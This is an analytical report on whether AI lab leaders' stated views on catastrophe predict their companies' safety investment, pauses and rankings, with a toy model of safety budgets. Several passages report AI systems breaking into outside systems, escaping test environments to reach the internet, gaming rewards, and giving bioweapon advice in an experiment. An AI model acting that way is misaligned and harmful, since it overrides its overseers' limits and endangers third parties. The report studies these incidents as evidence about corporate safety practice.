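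Developers' compute figures would be hard to compare even if they all defined safety the same way. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division get chips from their parent companies, and Epoch AI could not cleanly separate their frontier research from work that supports businesses such as advertising. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute that ran its models in Microsoft's own products, whereas Anthropic pays when other companies' cloud services run Claude. Epoch AI thinks its compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10% to 25% depending on how these arrangements are treated.

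### What counts as safety work?

Some research could reasonably be counted as either safety or product development, because work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. For example, in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. They hoped it would help people control systems whose goals are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT helpful, and ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history.

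The choice of what to count as safety work can change the result more than any real difference between companies. Suppose that of 100 units of research compute, 6 go to work that only improves safety, 14 to work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 80 to work that only improves capabilities. A strict rule counts only the first group and gives a safety share of 6%, while a generous rule also counts the second and gives 20%. Two developers with identical research could truthfully publish these different figures. Anthropic used the strict rule.

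If a law or a public ranking depended on safety spending, companies would have a reason to relabel other work as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so they tried to define that work in a way that experts would apply fairly consistently and companies could not evade by redescribing a project. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect rule. When in doubt, they would count a project as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than letting a company speed up AI by calling the work something else.

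The same approach makes sense for measuring safety investment, as long as readers treat the result as a minimum. It will undercount spending by a developer that builds safety into its ordinary products instead of giving it to a separate team. But a generous rule would be worse, because a developer that spends heavily to stop its chatbot from insulting customers could report a large safety budget and have done little about catastrophes, just as breakdowns pushed up maintenance spending at Texas City.

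Ideally, a measure of a leader's priorities would count only the safety work that the company would not have done for profit alone, but outsiders can rarely tell which work that is.

### Counting safety staff

In March, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a "rough estimate" of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). She concluded that investment in these roles looks like a rounding error next to spending on making models more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

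Mentat objects that the count has no clear definition of safety. The count also depends on whether it includes people who work on safety part of the time. If 60 of a company's 2,000 employees work only on safety, its share is 3%. If another 400 of its engineers each spend one day a week testing models for dangerous behaviour, including their time adds the equivalent of 80 full-time staff and raises the share to 7%. Counting only full-time safety staff therefore makes a company that spreads safety work across its workforce look worse than one with a separate safety department, even if both do the same amount.

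The total workforce is also a poor comparison because it includes salespeople, lawyers and support staff. A developer that hires more salespeople lowers the share of its staff who work on safety, even if its safety research is no weaker.

Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI does more of the work. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Ten safety researchers who each direct hundreds of agents may get more done than a hundred did two years ago, but the same is true of the colleagues who make models more capable. How much each group gets done then depends on how many agents it has the compute to run.

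Olson's estimate is therefore too crude to rank companies with safety teams of similar size, but it is still useful for identifying very large differences. For example, no plausible change of definition would close the gap between xAI's two or three people and OpenAI's 200.

### Counting publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated the share of developers' published research that is about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. He used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a title as safety research if the estimated probability of safety was more than about half, then fitted a curve for each company to see how the share changed over time.

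The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from what it published around 2023, and that a newcomer judging by recent publications might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally on safety.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and Finke himself doubted that the count measures what people care about. He noted that Anthropic may simply have begun to publicise its products more. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Finke's program had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety posts. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its frontier models, which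 lowers its safety share.

The most serious problem with using publications to measure safety effort is that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. Suppose two companies each complete 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects in a year. The first publishes all of its safety projects and 10 of its capabilities projects, so safety makes up 67% of its publications. The second publishes 10 safety projects and 40 capabilities projects, which gives 20% and happens to match its true share. The first company looks more than three times as committed to safety because it keeps more of its capabilities research secret.

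Counting safety papers instead of using their share avoids this error but favours companies that publish a lot. A developer may also have a good reason to keep some safety work private, such as when it explains how to get past a model's safeguards. Publication counts may show whether one company's public output is changing, but they are the weakest way to compare companies.

### Grading what developers promise

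Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will respond to dangerous capabilities, are easier to compare because anyone can read them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 of them for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

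Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are to be expected when a young industry has to meet the standards of much older ones. But a developer that adopted the best existing practice among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

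The largest gap was in governance, which includes risk culture, board oversight and the division of responsibility. The median score was 20%, while a combination of the best existing practices would have earned 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is easier to improve because developers can copy other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

The scores for having an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main job is to watch for danger, are the closest measure of how leaders organise themselves. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the other eight developers scored zero. Seven of the 12 also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules.

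All 12 developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to describe their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments on important decisions, promising only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause. Such wording makes it hard to prove later that a company broke a promise.

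A framework score measures what a company promises, but the company can do less or more than that. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to make vaguer promises. The scores are also a year old, and several developers have since revised their frameworks.

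### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire the institute sent to the companies. The table shows the developers' average scores, where an A is 4 and an F is 0, and their grades in two of the six areas.

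| Developer | Score | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | D− | F |
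| Mistral | 0.33 | – | F | F | F |

The last column, existential safety, matters most here because it covers the disasters that AI leaders have warned about. It was also the industry's weakest area. The reviewers judged developers' efforts so far, including Anthropic's classifiers and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, to be "entirely inadequate". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did about as well as some American developers on current harms but failed on existential safety. The overall grade can therefore hide a developer's poor result in this area.

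The index partly rewards openness. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, but these have little direct effect on the ranking. Dropping the information-sharing grades and averaging the other five leaves the five American developers in the same order, and only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places. Publishing more also helps a company in the other areas, because reviewers cannot credit a safety measure they have never heard about, and this indirect effect is harder to remove.

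The reviewers knew which companies they were grading, so a company's general reputation may also have influenced their grades. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so it is not neutral either. But a strict panel would tend to lower every company's grade, so the institute's position matters more for the claim that the whole industry is failing than for the ranking.

The grades apply to companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades also leave out the second half of the year, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and OpenAI's new monitoring system in August.

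Unlike the framework scores, the index partly accounts for whether developers keep their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits Olson's count of two or three people.

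### Which measures are best for comparing companies?

The index's grades for separate areas, especially existential safety and risk assessment, are the best comparison now available. They cover five of the six leading American developers, and the same people graded each one by the same standards. The grades are precise enough to separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from Meta, and Meta from xAI, but not to show that OpenAI, with a D+ for existential safety, is ahead of Google DeepMind, with a D.

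SaferAI's framework scores are the best supplement to the index. They include Microsoft, which the index leaves out, and give detailed reasons that readers can check against each company's framework. Anthropic came first in both assessments, but the two results are not fully independent because the index also grades safety frameworks. Neither assessment measures spending, so a company with a small budget and a well-written policy could earn a good grade, while one that wastes a large budget could earn a poor one.

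Compute could become a better measure than either, because every developer uses it and computers can record where it goes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the hours used, the type of work, the model and the person responsible. The company would then publish the totals. In one of their invented examples, capabilities research takes 66% of a developer's compute. In another, where the industry has agreed to slow down, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

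Dean and Larsen admit that a simple version of the system would not be robust enough against companies that wanted to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, which would be accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%. But if the error is a share of a developer's total compute, it could equal or exceed everything the developer spends on safety research. Auditors would have to check safety work separately and much more closely.

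So far, only Anthropic has published a figure for the share of its research compute that goes to safety. If it repeats the measurement with the same rules, outsiders will be able to see whether the share has risen or fallen, but not how Anthropic ranks against other developers.

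## Do leaders' stated views predict what their companies do?

If leaders' stated views predict what their companies do, the developers with the most worried leaders should have the best safety practices, and a company should act differently after its leader's message changes. Available evidence gives little support to the first expectation and partial support to the second.

### Ranking the companies

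Five American developers have both a grade in the AI Safety Index and a leader whose statements can be scored. The table compares each company's rank in the July 2026 index with the sum of its leader's probability and severity scores from the earlier coding scheme. Hassabis represents Google DeepMind because he was still running it when the reviewers graded it.

| Developer | Leader | Stated concern (0 to 4) | Rank for concern | Rank in the index | Existential safety |
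|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | 4 | 1= | 1 | D+ |
| xAI | Musk | 4 | 1= | 5 | F |
| OpenAI | Altman | 3 | 3= | 2 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | 3 | 3= | 3 | D |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1, severity unclear | 5 | 4 | F |

The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.16, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). If the companies' order in the index were random, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur 80% of the time. Using only the existential safety grades raises the correlation to 0.25, while replacing Hassabis with Pichai, who is more worried, lowers it from 0.16 to 0.11.

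Leaving out xAI, Musk's company, changes the result drastically, to 0.95. This is weak evidence that leaders' stated views predict practice at the other four companies, because with so few companies, chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong, positive or negative, 17% of the time. Excluding a company because it fits badly would also make almost any theory look good.

Even a much better result would prove little with only five companies, which can be ranked in 120 different orders. One order matches a given ranking exactly, and four others swap just two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9. So five of the 120 orders have a correlation of 0.9 or more, and another five have −0.9 or less. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of a correlation at least as strong as 0.9 in either direction (the exact two-sided p-value) would be 10 / 120, or about 0.08, while researchers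 usually want less than 0.05.

Only a perfect match would pass that test, with a p-value of 2 / 120, or about 0.02. But the index cannot reliably separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so even a perfect match would depend partly on luck in the grading. A weak correlation would not show that leaders' views are irrelevant either, because a real but moderate link would rarely put all five companies in the right order.

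### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk is the clearest case of a leader whose company's conduct doesn't match his stated views. He incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. In July 2025 the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, a day later and did not publish a report on its safety tests until August. The index's reviewers later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

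Musk may accept more risk than other leaders, as his statements suggest. He may also disagree with them about what makes AI safe. In 2023 he argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be good for people because it would find them interesting. A leader who believes that has little reason to hire hundreds of testers, even if he thinks AI could be very dangerous. In that case, his view of what makes AI safe would predict his safety budget better than his view of how large the risk is.

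Zuckerberg's stated views also don't match what Meta does, but the gap is smaller and in the other direction. He has said the least about catastrophe, yet Meta's index score is twice xAI's. Meta is an older company that has dealt with privacy regulators for years, so it may have lawyers and compliance staff who write safety policies whatever Zuckerberg thinks.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

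Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its industry, founders and legal form mostly stay the same. OpenAI is the oldest test case. In July 2023, about five weeks after the Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction that Altman signed, the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence. Its new Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had four years to solve the main technical problems.

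The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, spread over the four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team would get 20, or five a year. If the whole company used 50 units in the first year and 400 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 10% to about 1% even if OpenAI kept its promise.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told Fortune that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that it never received close to the promised amount. Leike resigned that month, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. No public figure exists for how much compute the team received,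 so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

OpenAI's promise in 2023 therefore matched Altman's stated concern, but the company did not follow through with the spending. His concern may still have been sincere. ChatGPT's success had made chips scarce, and OpenAI had published no way for outsiders to check how it allocated them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models reached certain thresholds and it could not be sure they would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced this rule with more flexible responses, and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Anthropic mainly argued that a developer that paused alone would let less careful competitors set the pace, PC Gamer reports.

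Amodei had published his long warning about powerful AI only a month before the company weakened its promise, so his stated concern was still high at the time. Stelling and colleagues had found in 2025 that several developers had weakened their safety frameworks without clearly explaining why. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat on safety unless companies publish and justify each change.

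Anthropic still slowed its own work after weakening its promise. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff discarded three days of training on the Claude Mythos Preview model in February because it was learning to game its rewards. In April they spent about a month without making changes to the company's reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error, and found problems in more than 10% of these environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

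Anthropic's promises alone would suggest that it became less cautious in the spring of 2026. Its account of its own conduct suggests the opposite, but it wrote that account in August, when it had a reason to show that it had been careful.

### Who paused in August?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained access to other organisations' systems. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on its unreleased model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns before.

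Anthropic said a week later that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public.

The companies differed less than their mid-August announcements suggested. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after the July incidents, along with some tests of its models' hacking skills. It was probably holding back some training at about the time it said no pause was necessary. The two positions are compatible, because the risk report concerned safeguards for its most capable models, while the pause applied to particular environments that needed better monitoring.

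For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also held off on its largest planned run of this kind while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many projects involving Astra had to wait until they met a stricter security standard, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. The company said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

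OpenAI did not wait long to release Astra. It was out by 4 September, four weeks after the first slowdown, when the AI critic Gary Marcus attacked the release. *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) argues that OpenAI lacks the judgement to be trusted with the technology. A week later, Altman was discussing with staff whether rivals might agree to a voluntary pause, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Meanwhile, Astra was in such heavy use that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power.

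Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet. The table lists the two companies' main disclosed delays of 2026.

| Company | When | What it delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to reinforcement-learning environments | About a month | Faulty tasks and gaming of rewards |
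| Anthropic | After the July incidents | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Models' unauthorised access to real systems |
| OpenAI | By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI | By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | No end date given | More evidence of alignment needed |
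| OpenAI | September | Training of its most powerful models | Not stated | A model reached the internet without permission |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Both companies had paused some training in August, before Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September and Altman agreed. If the leaders' stated views had driven the pauses, the statements would probably have come first. The incidents seem more likely to have changed the companies' actions first and their leaders' statements shortly afterwards.

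Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Amodei disclosed on 30 November is the best example of a company acting on its leader's stated views. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but postponed the start to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

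*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. According to Lotz, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

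At the same time, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work. That is a large number compared with the roughly 170 full-time safety staff that Olson counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. But by early summer, most of the teams that Anthropic reassigned in April had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs, so the new moves may also be temporary.

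The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait should slow that research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would lose nearly half its lead. But in September he had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about 12% of one year.

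How much Anthropic gives up by pausing also depends on what it does with the chips during the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic says outside evaluators have started working inside the company, as Amodei promised in September. If they can see the original schedule and how the company uses its chips, they could answer the commenter's question.

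### "Not a safe AI company"

Twelve days before Amodei disclosed the delay, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the same nonprofit's warning about extinction in 2023. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped in February.

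The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories are safety researchers, and others are accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do, so the number of signatures is stronger evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for any particular safety measure.

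Anthropic's defence is that competing at the frontier lets it change the whole industry. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. He argued that other companies copy its responsible practices because they want to attract the same recruits and customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

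Both sides can be right about the facts. Anthropic has delayed training and weakened its promise to pause, and it continues to build the kind of system it warns about. The statement judges the company by how much danger it creates, while Amodei compares it with what other developers would do without it. The public record can't settle which standard is fairer, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic.

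### Other explanations

Leaders' words and companies' actions might be linked even if the leaders' views had no effect. For example, worried founders might hire worried staff, who then push the company towards caution. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favour of pacing AI development. A copy of the list posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, which leaves at most 18 at all other employers, including Musk's company.

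These numbers rank the five developers in the same order as the AI Safety Index. A perfect match passes the usual statistical test, but it is weaker evidence after several other comparisons have failed, because trying enough measures will eventually produce a match. The counts also aren't adjusted for company size, and employees sign more readily where their managers approve. Still, the list suggests that Musk's stated concern may have had so little visible effect because few people at his company share it.

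Staff can also put pressure on a leader by leaving. Before its August announcement, OpenAI lost several senior people who worked on safety or ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A chief executive who did not fear AI might therefore have paused just to keep staff.

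Revenue explains little of the difference between companies. Google had the most revenue in 2025, followed by Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the correlation between this order and the index is only 0.1. But money may help explain when a company acts. Anthropic's long delay coincided with its stock market debut, when it had more cash than ever. With less money and the same leader, it might have started training in November.

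Laws and customers may also require safety measures. California's rules on safety frameworks apply to all the large American developers, so they may explain why even companies with unworried leaders publish something, but they can't easily explain why Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI in the index. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have strong reasons to avoid a model that leaks data or ignores instructions, so some of what looks like Amodei's influence could be a response to customer demand.

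Incidents are the strongest rival explanation for the events of August and September. Amodei named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for changing his mind, and OpenAI cited it when explaining its own slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. However, the company had paused some of its research systems immediately afterward.

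Incidents can't be the whole explanation, though. Every major developer had reported some kind of security incident by mid-August, according to Axios, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have paused training in response. Leaders' views, staff pressure or the seriousness of the incidents could explain the difference. Amodei also says no incident prompted the November delay, although it came soon after a summer with many incidents.

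A change of leader could help separate these explanations. Hassabis handed daily control of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu in August, while the parent company, the applicable laws and most of the staff stayed the same. If the unit's safety practices change noticeably over the next year or two and its rivals' practices do not, that would be better evidence of a leader's influence than any ranking of five companies.

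### What do stated views predict?

Leaders' stated views seem to predict their companies' research agendas fairly well, except at Musk's company. In January Amodei named biological attacks as his greatest worry. By October Anthropic had built an automated system to attack its own safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with the outside experts it pays to find weaknesses, using eight test questions on each of three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human result in all 24 cases, and it took a day or two, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months.

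Anthropic also studies loss of control in ways that few customers would ask for. In an experiment it described in August, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the simulated security tests. This research fits the fears Amodei and his colleagues describe, though the same fears could have come from the researchers themselves.

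Leaders' stated views are moderately linked to what their companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described embarrassing failures in detail, and Anthropic admitted that it accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach the models to hide that reasoning. But xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although its leader claims to be as worried as Amodei. In Finke's count, which missed some of Anthropic's safety posts, safety also made up a shrinking share of the company's publications while Amodei's warnings continued. A worried leader may make a company more open about danger without making safety a larger share of what it publishes.

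The evidence on spending is too thin to support a grade above weak. OpenAI's pledge is the only large public promise of compute that outsiders have been able to track over time, and the company apparently didn't keep it. Anthropic's 6% figure covers a single week, so outsiders can't tell whether the share rose when Amodei's message became more urgent. Promises to pause are also a poor guide to actual delays, since Anthropic dropped one such promise in February and made its longest disclosed delay in November.

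Leaders' stated views have so far predicted little about how fast their companies develop AI. Altman told Fortune in September that safety must determine OpenAI's pace, but the company had released Astra less than two weeks earlier. In *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei has accepted a real delay, but Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year. Altman and Amodei both now say that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, but they have slowed particular projects by only weeks or months.

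## Why might a leader who fears catastrophe spend little on preventing it?

Musk and Amodei both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, yet Musk's company had almost no safety staff and Amodei's has slowed its work by only weeks. Insincerity could explain this, but sincere leaders may also spend little if they think cheap precautions are enough, ignore losses that fall on strangers, or expect a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

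### A simple model of a safety budget

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A leader believes that a new AI system has a chance p of causing a catastrophe if the company spends nothing on prevention, and counts the loss as L billion dollars. Spending s billion dollars lowers the chance to pe^(−ks), where k is how effective the leader thinks the spending is. If k is 0.5, each extra billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The leader wants to minimise the sum of the spending and the expected loss:

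s + pLe^(−ks)

One more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by kpLe^(−ks) dollars, which shrinks as the budget grows. The leader should stop when that saving falls to exactly one dollar, which gives the best budget:

s* = ln(kpL) / k

If kpL is 1 or less, even the first dollar spent saves no more than a dollar, so the leader spends nothing. The table shows the best budget for each of five leaders and the risk each believes would remain after spending it.

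| Believed chance (p) | Effectiveness (k) | Loss counted (L) | Best budget | Believed remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | $1,000 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.5 | $1,000 billion | $9.2 billion | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1 | $1,000 billion | $5.3 billion | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.5 | $100 billion | $4.6 billion | 2% |
| 20% | 0.5 | $10 billion | Nothing | 20% |

The second leader thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as the first does, but spends only twice as much. The first billions spent remove most of the risk, so spending $4.6 billion more than the less worried leader is enough to lower a 20% chance to the same 0.2%.

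The exact ratio depends on each billion dollars removing the same fraction of the remaining risk. If later billions remove a smaller fraction, so that the chance falls to p/(1 + ks), the two budgets become $4.3 billion and $18 billion, and spending still rises much less than the estimated chance of catastrophe.

The third leader, Carla from the first section, is as frightened as the second but has twice as much confidence in the company's methods, so she spends $5.3 billion instead of $9.2 billion. If the methods work only half as well as she thinks, her budget leaves a 1.4% chance of catastrophe, 14 times her own estimate. Under the alternative formula, the same difference in confidence cuts the budget from $18 billion to about $13 billion.

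A leader may also spend little because they think money hardly reduces the risk. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and a loss of $1,000 billion, the best budget peaks at about $74 billion when k, the leader's estimate of how effectively spending reduces the risk, is near 0.014. The best budget is zero when k is 0.005 or less. A low budget could therefore come from a leader who thinks the problem is nearly solved or from one who thinks it is hopeless.

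If the model is roughly right, leaders' confidence in their own methods should predict spending at least as well as their estimates of the danger. Musk's idea that a curious AI would be good for people implies that making AI safe would cost very little. Amodei's statement that good choices can make the risks "very small" is more ambiguous, because he may think those choices are expensive.

### Losses that fall on other people

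In the model, a leader's spending depends on p and L only through their product. A leader who counts a tenth of the loss spends as much as one who counts all of it but thinks the disaster is a tenth as likely, so the first and fourth leaders in the table have the same budget. The fifth counts only $10 billion of the loss and spends nothing, despite putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

A company has a financial reason to count only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so in purely financial terms the end of the world costs them the same as a bankruptcy. If a risky project succeeds, they keep much of the gain.

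Even a selfish leader should count extinction as a large loss, because it would kill them and their family. Leaders have a stronger incentive to ignore harm from disasters that would mostly hurt strangers, such as an attack by a customer who used a model to make a biological weapon. If leaders ignored outsiders' losses, their companies would spend more on preventing the theft of their models than on preventing such attacks. Anthropic's work on safeguards against biological weapons is some evidence that leaders don't ignore these losses, although an attack could also ruin the company.

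### Racing to be the careful one in front

Rivals also affect the model by creating risk that a leader's own safety budget can't reduce. Suppose a leader sees a 20% chance of catastrophe but attributes 18 of those percentage points to other companies' systems. The leader's spending can reduce only the remaining two points, so the best budget drops from $9.2 billion to $4.6 billion.

A leader who fears catastrophe may decide that money does more good keeping the company ahead than it would if spent on prevention. This is the reasoning behind the "calculated bet" that Lawfare quotes from Anthropic. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) summarises Amodei's hope that a safety-conscious company could build the most powerful AI first and set the norms for everyone else.

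The argument that racing reduces risk can be correct. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if a careful company leads and 30% if a careless one does. The careful company has a 70% chance of leading if it races and a 20% chance if it slows down. The overall risk is then 16% if it races and 26% if it slows down.

This calculation assumes that racing changes who leads without making the race more dangerous. If the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety and adds 12 percentage points to the risk in both cases, the risk with racing rises to 28% and racing becomes the worse choice. The result also depends on how much safer the careful company is, which its leader is poorly placed to judge. If every leader thinks their company is the careful one, all of them will race.

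The plan to set norms also depends on competitors. *Two Anthropics* argues that the faster Anthropic grows, the more its case for safety depends on rivals copying its practices, but the less reason they have to copy a company that is taking their business. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but they may have developed them independently under the same regulatory pressure.

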